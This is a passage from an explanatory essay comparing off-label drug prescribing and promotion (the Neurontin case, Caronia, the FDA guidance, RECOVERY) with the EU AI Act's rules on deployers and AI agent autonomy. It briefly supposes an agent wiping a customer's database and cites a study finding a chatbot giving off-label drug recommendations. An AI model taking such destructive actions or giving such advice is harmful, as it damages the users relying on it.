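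A developer might argue that it warned the deployer and the deployer chose, so it should be able to rely on the deployer as a drug manufacturer relies on the doctor. Under a related American rule for industrial goods, a supplier can sometimes rely on an expert buyer to warn its own workers. That rule could reasonably protect a developer whose customer is a bank with its own security staff. It fits badly when the customer is a beginner who has clicked through a warning, because the beginner may not understand the risk and has no professional duty to anyone else. The FDA also reviews the wording of a drug's warnings, whereas a developer writes its own.

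### The European Union's answer

The EU's AI Act gives some deployers much less freedom than a doctor has. Its rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents all help define the intended purpose. The Act does not count people using AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers.

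The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises these as systems intended either as safety components of certain regulated products, listed in Annex I of the Act, or for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, listed in Annex III. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* adds that deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

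Suppose the instructions for an employer's hiring software require a recruiter to review every rejection. If the employer lets the software send rejections on its own, it breaches Article 26 by departing from the instructions, whereas a doctor who departs from a drug label breaks no such rule.

Article 25(1)(c) covers deployers that change what a system is for. If a company takes a general-purpose assistant that its provider hasn't classed as high-risk and uses it to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and having the system assessed against the Act's requirements. This is like requiring a doctor who wants to prescribe a drug for a new disease to take over the manufacturer's job of applying for approval for that use.

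AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, then requires the original provider to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give technical access for testing. This would give deployers information they usually lack. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Bertuzzi's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025) reported that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. A company that ignores such an exclusion could have to meet all of a provider's duties without the original provider's help.

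Simply excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not keep a provider's general-purpose system out of the high-risk class, according to *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May on the European Commission's draft guidelines. The difficulty stems from the AI Act's design. Boine and Rolnick (2023) pointed out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that lawmakers built the proposal around intended purposes, an idea from product safety law, even though models without one, such as GPT-3, already existed.

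The Act classifies systems by purpose. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the draft guidelines keep a system in the high-risk class even if a person checks its decisions, because the checking doesn't change what the system is for. The reverse should also hold, though this is an inference. Removing human approval from a coding agent doesn't give it a high-risk purpose such as hiring, so "Allow all" alone wouldn't make the agent high-risk or its user a provider. The Act restricts a deployer's choice of autonomy where the system is already high-risk and its instructions call for supervision. For most ordinary coding agents, neither Article 25(1)(c) nor Article 26 would limit the setting.

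None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For now, an employer that changes how it supervises its hiring software has to look to other law, such as data protection and discrimination rules.

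### Do large deployers know best?

Defenders of local discretion can reply that a large deployer may know its own setting better than any developer does, so requiring it to follow the developer's instructions could make things worse. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) partly support this in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They write about companies that modify models, rather than those that use them unchanged, and observe that such companies often have sector knowledge that the original developer lacks. The developer is also unlikely to foresee every change its customers will make.

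The same article warns that companies further down the chain may know only part of how a model was built and have limited access to it, so they can miss risks or be unable to fix them. For example, additional training on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

The deployer and the developer tend to know different parts of the risk. A bank that deploys an AI model knows which of its databases has a backup and what an hour without payments would cost. The developer has seen the model work for thousands of customers and knows more about how often it deletes the wrong thing. A sound decision depends on both how much harm a failure would do and how often failures happen. Doctors can often get the frequency of side effects from the label and the trials, and combine it with what they know about the patient. A bank has to estimate the failure rate from what the developer discloses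 or from its own tests.

Testing helps, but rare failures take many trials to detect. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without a serious error, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%, provided the real work resembles the tests. At 1,000 tasks a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly ten serious errors. Unlike a large deployer, a small one probably can't pay for thousands of tests in a disposable copy of its systems.

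Most deployers are not banks. Williams and colleagues report that one Microsoft service through which organisations use and modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customers in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The case for more freedom therefore applies to deployers that can show they have tested the agent, kept backups and put someone competent in charge. Medicine already makes a similar distinction, since some states let doctors prescribe off-label alone but require nurse practitioners to have an agreement with a doctor.

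Knowing the setting also doesn't give a deployer a reason to protect everyone in it. A bank may know how an agent's mistake would affect its customers and still accept the risk, if the bank keeps the savings and the customers bear most of the loss.

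## Why manufacturers may not promote uses that doctors may prescribe

In the United States, a doctor may prescribe amitriptyline for nerve pain, but its manufacturer may not send a sales representative to recommend it for that use. The manufacturer earns more when doctors choose the drug, while the doctor usually earns nothing extra. Unlike the doctor, a bank that deploys an AI agent may profit from risks that its customers bear.

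### How the ban works

The ban depends on a product's intended use. According to the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), a company may not put a product on the interstate market for an intended use that the agency hasn't approved, even if the agency has approved the product for another use. The FDA infers the intended use from labels, advertisements, promotional claims and any other relevant source. If a sales representative recommends an epilepsy drug for migraine, prosecutors can treat the recommendation as evidence that the company intended the drug for that use.

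The FDA clarified in 2021 that a manufacturer doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors prescribe the drug for that use. Without that limit, companies could hardly sell amitriptyline lawfully, since they know that doctors often prescribe it off-label for pain.

One purpose of the ban is to give companies a reason to run trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that promoting a drug for a new use would earn $300 million, and that a trial would cost $50 million and have a 60% chance of success. If the company may promote the use only after approval, running the trial would earn it 0.6 × $300 million − $50 million, or $130 million on average. If it may promote the use immediately, it can earn the $300 million without a trial, and running one would cost $50 million and put existing sales at risk.

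The other main purpose is to keep the doctor's judgement independent. Doctors can weigh only the evidence they know about, and a seller has reason to show them the favourable part. The FDA notes that an ineffective drug can harm patients even if it has no side effects, because they lose the chance of a treatment that works. It also says that punishing false claims afterwards is not enough on its own, because by then patients have already taken the drug.

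### How Parke-Davis sold gabapentin

The best-known case concerns gabapentin, which Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, sold as Neurontin. In December 1993 the FDA approved it only for use alongside other drugs to treat epileptic seizures. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company then promoted it for bipolar disorder, various kinds of pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and several other conditions. It also promoted gabapentin as a sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had specifically rejected.

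Sales representatives raised these uses with doctors who hadn't asked about them. "Medical liaisons" did the same while presenting themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts. The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings", which included trips to Hawaii, Florida and the 1996 Atlanta Olympics but little consulting. It also paid some doctors to let a representative sit in on appointments and suggest treatments. When a speaker at one supposedly independent educational event planned unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would highlight the drug's benefits.

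Parke-Davis also hired two communications companies to produce articles on off-label uses for the medical literature, and paid clinicians to work with ghostwriters, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine. Steinman and colleagues, who studied the company's internal documents, linked seven published articles to this sponsorship. Four reached favourable conclusions and three were neutral.

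Warner-Lambert decided not to seek approval for any of the new uses of gabapentin. The drug's patent was due to expire, and the company feared that a wider label would help generic copies compete with a successor drug it was developing. This complicates the argument that the ban on promotion pushes manufacturers to run trials and seek approval if they want new sales, because Warner-Lambert chose to promote the unapproved uses illegally instead.

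David Franklin, a former medical liaison, sued in 1996 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The case centred on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, which did not cover many of these prescriptions. Franklin argued that by persuading doctors to write them, the company had caused false claims on public funds. His lawyer told CBS News that Medicaid had paid tens of millions of dollars for prescriptions it should not have covered.

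In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two criminal counts and pay a $240 million fine. It also agreed to pay $152 million to settle federal and state Medicaid claims, and $38 million for harm to consumers and a programme to correct the effects of its marketing. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Pfizer had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, after the conduct that led to the criminal charges, and had to follow a compliance programme. Insurers also sued, and Pfizer later agreed to pay them $325 million, according to Law360's *Pfizer To Pay $325M To End Neurontin Off-Label Suit*.

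KFF Health News' *Pfizer Settles Neurontin Medicaid Fraud Case for $430 Million* cites studies in which more than 90% of Neurontin prescriptions were off-label. Annual sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. The Department of Justice attributed only part of the growth in off-label sales to illegal marketing. Some doctors would have tried the drug anyway, particularly for pain.

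### What the evidence on gabapentin showed

The company was wrong about some uses of gabapentin and partly right about others. It kept promoting the drug for bipolar disorder even after a study found that a placebo worked as well or better. But *Off-label use of medicines in South Africa* cites a review by Wiffen and colleagues that found gabapentin effective at 1,800 to 3,600 mg a day for pain from diabetic nerve damage and for pain that persists after shingles. The benefit was limited. In the diabetic trials, 38% of patients taking gabapentin had substantial relief, compared with 21% of those taking a placebo. The FDA approved the drug for pain after shingles in 2002.

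In the late 1990s, Parke-Davis told doctors that gabapentin helped both bipolar disorder and nerve pain. Doctors could not tell from the pitch which use was sound, and reading the journals might not have helped much. Vedula and colleagues (2009) examined internal documents on 20 company-sponsored trials of gabapentin for off-label uses. Only 12 of the trials had been published, and in eight of those the published main outcome differed from the one in the trial's original plan.

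Changing the main outcome can make a useless drug look effective. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that reports that outcome as the main result may mislead readers even if it describes the outcome accurately. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, another study of the Neurontin documents, notes that no regulation required companies to publish all their findings, so they could circulate the favourable ones.

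The penalties did not end off-label promotion. Neurontin's sales in 2003 alone were about $2.7 billion, more than six times the 2004 settlement. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over the promotion of four other drugs. According to ABC News' *Pfizer fined $2.3 billion for illegal marketing in off-label drug case*, they included Lyrica, Neurontin's successor.

Other companies faced similar accusations. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* analysed 41 whistleblower complaints and found that 35 alleged promotion for diseases the drugs weren't approved to treat. One whistleblower said that managers wanted higher sales to make the company more attractive to a buyer. These are allegations from cases in which an insider came forward, so they can't show how common illegal promotion was. They do suggest that enforcing the ban requires insiders and prosecutors.

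### The free-speech challenge

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects commercial speech, though less strongly than political speech. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York relied on this protection to overturn a sales representative's conviction. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor cooperating with investigators had recorded Caronia promoting it for other conditions, including fibromyalgia, a disorder that causes widespread pain.

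Prosecutors said they had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use. The court concluded, by two votes to one, that they had prosecuted him for the speech itself. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for these conditions, and almost anyone else could discuss such uses, so the majority saw little reason to silence the manufacturer. The dissenting judge warned that the decision threatened the approval system, because a company whose drug was approved for one use could promote it for others without proving that it worked for them.

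The ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, does not protect false or misleading claims, and leaves room for prosecutors to use speech as evidence of intent. The majority listed other ways for the government to limit the danger, including caps on off-label prescriptions and bans on especially worrying uses. Caps and bans would restrict doctors directly, so loosening the rules for manufacturers could leave doctors with less freedom to prescribe.

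*Amarin v. FDA* (2015) extended the argument from a representative to a company. The FDA had approved Amarin's fish-oil drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The drug also lowered moderately high levels, but the FDA refused to approve that use because it doubted that the reduction would prevent heart attacks. A federal judge in New York ruled that Amarin could make truthful and non-misleading statements to doctors about that use, and the FDA settled the case in 2016.

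Amarin was already running a large trial that counted heart attacks and strokes directly. In 2018 it reported about 25% fewer serious cardiovascular events among patients taking the drug, and the FDA widened the label the next year, although critics argued that the mineral oil used as a placebo had exaggerated the benefit. Amarin finished the trial after winning the right to speak, which supporters of looser rules can cite as evidence for their side. But it had started the trial years earlier, when it still needed approval to promote the use, so the case doesn't show whether companies would run such trials if they could promote freely from the start.

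### What companies may tell doctors

The FDA's 2025 guidance is meant to give doctors useful information without letting companies run sales campaigns for unapproved uses. A company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbook material and material from digital reference services, and may add its own presentation of the findings. The material must be truthful and not misleading, and must give doctors what they need to judge its strengths and weaknesses. The company should also say that the FDA hasn't approved the use. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use.

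The studies companies share must be scientifically sound, but they need not be randomised trials. Observational studies and trials without a comparison group can qualify if they are well designed and conducted. Companies can therefore share evidence that would often be too weak to win approval. King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the final version widened what companies may say on their own initiative. The FDA issued the guidance in January 2025 but marked it as not yet for implementation, pending a federal review of its information-collection provisions.

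The FDA is less strict about independent publications than about company presentations because an outside publisher doesn't depend on sales of a particular drug. The gabapentin case shows a weakness in that reasoning. Even when a journal is independent, the company can pay for the article, choose which outcome to report and leave unfavourable trials unpublished.

### Would looser rules help?

The best argument for looser rules is that doctors will prescribe off-label anyway, and the manufacturer often knows most about the drug. If the manufacturer stays silent, a doctor may choose the wrong dose or miss a useful treatment. *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* acknowledges that some commentators believe sales representatives improve prescribing by bringing doctors important information. Others argue that the information is unbalanced.

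This argument is stronger for sharing evidence than for promotion. Companies promote the drugs that earn them the most, not necessarily those with the best evidence. Looser rules would do little for amitriptyline, because no company earns enough from it to pay for a campaign. They would help most with expensive drugs still under patent, whose manufacturers can best afford a trial. Requiring companies to publish all their results on a use before discussing it with doctors would provide much of the openness the argument calls for and reduce the danger of selective evidence.

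Doctors and patients can also get information about off-label uses from chatbots, without a manufacturer's sales pitch. In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) put 14,300 questions about 35 drugs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. An automated check flagged off-label recommendations in 15.4% of the answers. The test used drugs with known off-label uses, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. A chatbot's developer may have no stake in the drug, but a model trained on published articles can still reflect a drug company's selective reporting.

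### When the seller also sets the limits

AI developers are much more involved in their customers' decisions than drug manufacturers are supposed to be. The developer sets the default, writes the policy that defines permitted uses, and often earns more when customers let its agents do more work. It can also announce a more autonomous default, as Anthropic did in 2026. American consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, but a developer may truthfully promote a level of autonomy that no outside body has tested.

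Fear of losing customers gives AI developers a reason for restraint, but it may not be enough. A developer whose agent wipes a customer's database can lose that customer and several others. Drug companies also have reputations to lose, yet Parke-Davis promoted gabapentin for bipolar disorder despite evidence that it didn't work.

The drug rule can't be applied directly to AI, because without an approved use there is no official limit for a developer's marketing to exceed. A regulator can still compare what a company excludes in its terms with what it encourages customers to do, and the European Union is considering a test of this kind.

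### Uses that a provider disclaims but expects

The intended purpose of a general-purpose system is open to dispute under the EU's AI Act, and Bertuzzi set out the competing readings in 2025. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, suggested that providers could distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and failing to prevent that use, which would shift most of the responsibility to the deployer. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy expressly allows such a use has accepted it as one of the system's purposes.

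That gives providers a reason to forbid high-risk uses, even if they expect some customers to ignore the ban. Bertuzzi imagined a case in which Microsoft bars customers from using its Copilot assistant to screen job applications, but one employee does so anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. A provider that fails to meet its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

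Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. A use would also count if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it, even if the provider's terms exclude it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment and human resources in their marketing.

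Under the draft guidelines, foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A provider that clearly excludes a high-risk use in all its materials should therefore avoid the high-risk classification, even if some customers ignore the exclusion. Technical safeguards can also count. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft's section on elections exempts general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines the request.

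The draft guidelines are stricter than American drug law in one respect. A drug company that knows about an off-label use and says nothing generally isn't held to intend it. But an AI provider that markets its system for almost everything could be held to intend its use in hiring, even if it never mentions hiring. The guidelines would not bind the courts, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

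OpenAI's health product shows how close a use that a company disclaims can be to one it advertises. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" but invited people to connect their medical records and ask about recent test results. More than 260 physicians had helped OpenAI work out what makes a health answer helpful or harmful. The company did not offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

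OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions by the American launch in July. The company promoted GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest model yet for health and reported progress in recognising when someone may need urgent care. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) described the product as part of a race among technology companies to become the first place consumers go for healthcare.

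Suppose a user with burning feet connects blood test results showing high sugar and asks what might be wrong. A useful answer would mention diabetic nerve damage, and doing so is hard to distinguish from the first step of a diagnosis. OpenAI can fairly reply that such an answer helps the user decide to see a doctor, and that testing by physicians makes the product safer. Regulators should be wary of treating that testing as proof of intent, since a company could then protect itself by testing less. The uses OpenAI invites are better evidence of intent, and they are close to the use it disclaims.

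The disclaimer also covers products for professionals. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet the same terms state that users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should apply independent professional judgement in decisions about patients, and OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* recommends that product and ChatGPT for Clinicians for clinical settings. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to offer others tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI writes that rule and is also the first to judge whether its own consumer product gives such advice.

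OpenAI has also loosened a default in the health product. At the July launch, ChatGPT asked permission before using connected records, unless the user chose to always allow it. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI's terms make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. A drug manufacturer can also leave much of the responsibility for an unapproved use to the doctor, but the law forbids it to promote that use.

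## How new uses are discovered, tested and added to the label

The ban on off-label promotion is partly meant to push manufacturers to test new uses of their drugs. But the idea for a new use often comes from a doctor who notices an unexpected effect in a patient. If all goes well, other doctors see the same effect, researchers run trials, specialists add the use to treatment guidelines, and a company applies to add it to the label, though many new uses never reach that last step.

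### From a doctor's observation to a label

Propranolol is an old drug for high blood pressure and heart problems. Doctors in Bordeaux gave it to a child with a heart condition who also had an infantile haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels that usually enlarges during a baby's first months. Within a day the growth had softened and begun to change colour. The doctors saw similar effects in other children, and in 2008 they published a short report on 11 of them.

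A case report like this can't prove the drug caused the change, because it has no untreated group for comparison. But these growths rarely shrink within days at that age, so doctors elsewhere had good reason to try the drug. In 2013 a group of specialists published advice on doses and monitoring. The main trial randomly assigned 460 infants to propranolol or a placebo. The growth disappeared, or nearly did, in 60% of infants on the best-performing dose and in 4% of those on placebo. American and European regulators approved a liquid form for infants in 2014.

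Propranolol's new use was added to the label partly because a company could expect to earn money from it. According to *On-Label or Off-Label* (Verbaanderd, Rooman and colleagues, 2020), the company reformulated the drug for children and sold it in Europe under a new brand name, Hemangiol. A European scheme for children's versions of off-patent medicines gave the product ten years of protection from competitors.

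### How often doctors find new uses

In a study published in 2006, Harold DeMonaco, Ayfer Ali and Eric von Hippel measured how often doctors discover new uses for drugs. They searched five years of medical literature for new uses of 29 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA had approved in 1998, and found 143, or about five per drug. They then traced the first report of each use and asked its authors whether the idea was theirs. They counted a use as a "field discovery" if it came out of clinical practice, without the involvement of researchers at drug companies or universities. Practising clinicians made 82 of the 143 discoveries, or 57%.

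That figure is based on published reports of new uses, and later trials may have shown that some of those uses were worthless. It also leaves out anything doctors noticed but never wrote up. Even so, 57% is a high share for people whom nobody pays to look for new uses. The drugs were also new to the market, which is when their manufacturers had the most reason to look for new uses themselves.

Von Hippel and DeMonaco's *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations* reports that doctors who make a valuable discovery typically put little effort into publicising it, even though such efforts help other doctors adopt it. The discoverer has to do this work, while the benefit goes mostly to other doctors' patients. A manufacturer would pay to publicise a new use, but it generally may not promote the use until the FDA has approved it.

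### Dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine

In early 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, so they tried many existing drugs, and their choices varied widely. *Use of repurposed and adjuvant drugs in hospital patients with covid-19* compared hospital records from the United States, South Korea, Spain and China. The share of patients who received lopinavir-ritonavir, a drug combination for HIV, ranged from 0% in one American dataset to 50% in a Spanish hospital group.

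Doctors also tried dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, and hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Hydroxychloroquine was more popular. A closely related drug, chloroquine, had acted against the virus in the laboratory, and some observational studies had reported a benefit. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020. In one group of 1,376 hospital patients in New York that spring, 59% received it (cited in Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021, *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*). Meanwhile, many guidelines advised against steroids.

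RECOVERY, a British trial at 176 hospital organisations, tested both drugs. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the available treatments. If a doctor thought a drug was clearly right or clearly wrong for a patient, the trial left that patient out of the comparison for that drug. The main outcome was death within 28 days. Patients and staff knew who was getting which drug, but that could hardly affect how deaths were counted.

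Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the dexamethasone results, and Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) those for hydroxychloroquine.

| Patients in the RECOVERY trial | Deaths within 28 days, with the drug | Deaths within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, patients on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
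| Dexamethasone, patients not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% |

Dexamethasone reduced the death rate by 17% overall, after adjustment for age (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). Among patients on ventilators, it saved roughly one life for every eight people treated. Among patients who didn't need oxygen, the death rate was higher with the drug than without it. That difference could be chance, since the confidence interval ran from an 8% lower death rate to a 55% higher one, but a doctor who gave dexamethasone to every COVID-19 patient would have treated the least ill without evidence that it helped them, and possibly harmed them.

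Hydroxychloroquine didn't reduce deaths, and patients who took it stayed in hospital longer (a median of 16 days against 13). Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 trials with 10,012 patients and found slightly more deaths with the drug (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.20). RECOVERY and another large trial that used fairly high doses supplied most of those patients.

The answer is less certain for people treated at home. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* compared 190 patients who took the drug with 194 who didn't. Between 3% and 4% of each group went into hospital or died, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect either way. The patients on hydroxychloroquine reported recovering after a median of seven days, against nine for the others, but they knew what they were taking, which may have influenced how they felt.

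Individual doctors could not have told which of these drugs worked by watching their own patients. If a doctor treated 50 people like those in the dexamethasone comparison, about 13 would die with usual care and about 11 with dexamethasone, but chance alone would often shift either number by three. A doctor could see propranolol working because its effect was large and fast. Most new uses of old drugs offer smaller benefits, often for illnesses that improve or worsen unpredictably.

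Doctors' discretion therefore helped to produce candidate treatments, and the trial showed which ones worked. Doctors had used steroids for years in related lung infections, despite weak evidence, and that experience helped keep steroids under consideration. But researchers deserve much of the credit for getting dexamethasone into the trial. REF 2021's *RECOVERY Trial*, the University of Oxford's account of its own work, says that Peter Horby, one of the trial's leaders, argued for including it despite concerns about steroids. His earlier research had suggested that steroids might help at the right dose and stage of illness.

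Off-label prescribing proved most valuable after the dexamethasone trial. The researchers announced the result on 16 June 2020, and the National Health Service (NHS) recommended the drug within four hours. Its use among American hospital patients with COVID-19 rose from 28% on 14 June to 52% two weeks later. The European Medicines Agency did not give manufacturers a template for adding COVID-19 to their dexamethasone labels until September. Many more patients would have died if doctors had needed to wait for the label.

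### Where the route breaks

Manufacturers of old, cheap drugs have little reason to pay for trials, so public bodies and charities often pay instead. Verbaanderd and colleagues counted about 70 non-cancer drugs in late-stage cancer trials. More than 95% of those trials had a non-commercial sponsor.

A successful trial doesn't by itself add the new use to the label. The British medicines regulator explained in a reply about hydroxychloroquine that only the company holding a product's authorisation can apply to change its indications (MHRA, 2021). EU rules are similar. A university may instead seek its own authorisation, but in 2019 the European Medicines Agency's application fee started at €291,800. The university would then have to monitor the drug's safety and keep its product information up to date, which few research groups can do.

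European regulators also accept applications based entirely on published studies, if doctors have used the drug for that purpose for at least ten years. Mitotane, a treatment for a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, was authorised this way in 2004, based on 220 published studies. European doctors had been prescribing it since 1959.

Even if many doctors try a drug for a new purpose, their experience adds little to medical knowledge when nobody records why they prescribed it. Jung, LePendu and colleagues (2014) observe in *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* that electronic health records usually don't link a drug to the disease it treats. American drug-safety monitoring also did not track off-label use at the time. The system that Wong and colleagues used to study antidepressants was unusual in recording the reason for each prescription.

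Jung and colleagues tried to recover the missing reasons from 9.5 million clinical notes. Their software counted how often a drug and a disease appeared in the same patient's record, compared that with the number expected by chance, and combined the result with what was already known about the drug. It examined more than 2.3 million drug-disease pairs and picked out 14,174 likely treatments. The researchers then removed known uses and kept only pairs supported by both FDA safety reports and medical journals, which left 403.

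There is good evidence that doctors prescribe drugs for those 403 uses, but it doesn't show that the drugs work. The method can also mistake a drug that causes a disease for one that treats it. The software listed etanercept, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for lupus. Researchers had tested it for that disease, but other reports suggested that it could cause lupus. A list like this is most useful for choosing what to test. Jung and colleagues identified 51 cheap, low-risk uses that might deserve a place on the label and 28 expensive, high-risk ones that needed scrutiny.

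Wide use can also make a trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug by asking for it may refuse to be assigned at random. If patients in the comparison group take the drug anyway, the trial loses much of its power. In RECOVERY, 92% of the hydroxychloroquine group received the drug, against 0.4% of the usual-care group. If 59% of the usual-care group had taken it, as in the New York hospitals, the difference in exposure would have fallen from about 92 percentage points to 33, and any effect on deaths would have looked about 36% as large. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference it has to detect, so RECOVERY would have needed nearly eight times as many patients.

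That calculation is a worst case, because doctors in a trial usually try to keep the comparison group off the drug. Direct evidence for the problem is also more limited than one might expect. Axfors and colleagues report that hydroxychloroquine trials struggled to recruit, but they attribute this to RECOVERY's negative result and the FDA's withdrawal of its emergency authorisation.

In *Optimizing the Trade-off Between Learning and Doing in a Pandemic*, Derek Angus, an American critical-care doctor, described the choice as one between "exploitation", where doctors act on their belief in a promising drug and prescribe it at once, and "exploration", where they test it. Exploitation may help today's patient if the belief is right, but exploration helps later patients even if it is wrong.

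In April 2020 the UK's chief medical officers and the NHS medical director wrote to all doctors. Their letter, *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), left prescribing decisions to each clinician but strongly discouraged off-label COVID-19 treatment outside a trial wherever a patient could join one. They called such treatment "a wasted opportunity to create information that will benefit others". The RECOVERY trial enrolled about one in ten COVID-19 patients in British hospitals and reached its dexamethasone result less than 100 days after researchers drafted the protocol.

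### Paying for studies in children, or requiring them

American law on children's medicines has the best-developed method for filling gaps in evidence. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to ask a manufacturer for particular studies in children and reward it with six extra months of protection from generic competition. Congress renewed the scheme in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002. A company earns the reward by completing the studies as requested, whether or not they show that the drug works.

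The extra protection also covers sales to adults. If a drug earns $1 billion a year, keeping generics off the market for another six months could be worth several hundred million dollars, far more than most studies in children cost. Patients and insurers pay for this through higher prices. The reward depends on the drug's sales, not on how badly children need it.

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 also lets the FDA require a manufacturer to study a product in children when it seeks approval for a new active ingredient, indication, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. The agency can waive the requirement, for example when the disease doesn't occur in children. The requirement generally covers only the disease named in the application, whereas under the incentive scheme the FDA can also request studies of other uses.

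Together, the two laws have led to about 1,000 label changes. Some add a dose for children, and others warn that a drug didn't work in children. Both kinds help doctors who would otherwise have to guess.

Neither law does much for a drug like amitriptyline, because it has no remaining protection to extend and companies have little reason to submit the kind of application that triggers the requirement. The 2002 Act therefore provides public funding for research on old drugs through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). For example, an NIH programme studied the antibiotic meropenem in very young infants, and the FDA later added doses for babies under three months to the label.

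Europe's ten-year protection for children's versions of old drugs has been less successful. Verbaanderd and colleagues found that by October 2019 regulators had granted only six such authorisations, including the one for Hemangiol, although researchers had proposed more than 100 opportunities to repurpose drugs for children. A likely reason is that the protection covers only the new product. If doctors can keep prescribing the cheap adult tablets, the company may never recover its costs.

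### France's supervised prescribing

France lets its medicines agency supervise a promising off-label use without waiting for the manufacturer to apply. Lawmakers created the system in 2011, after a scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors had widely prescribed for weight loss and that damaged some patients' heart valves.

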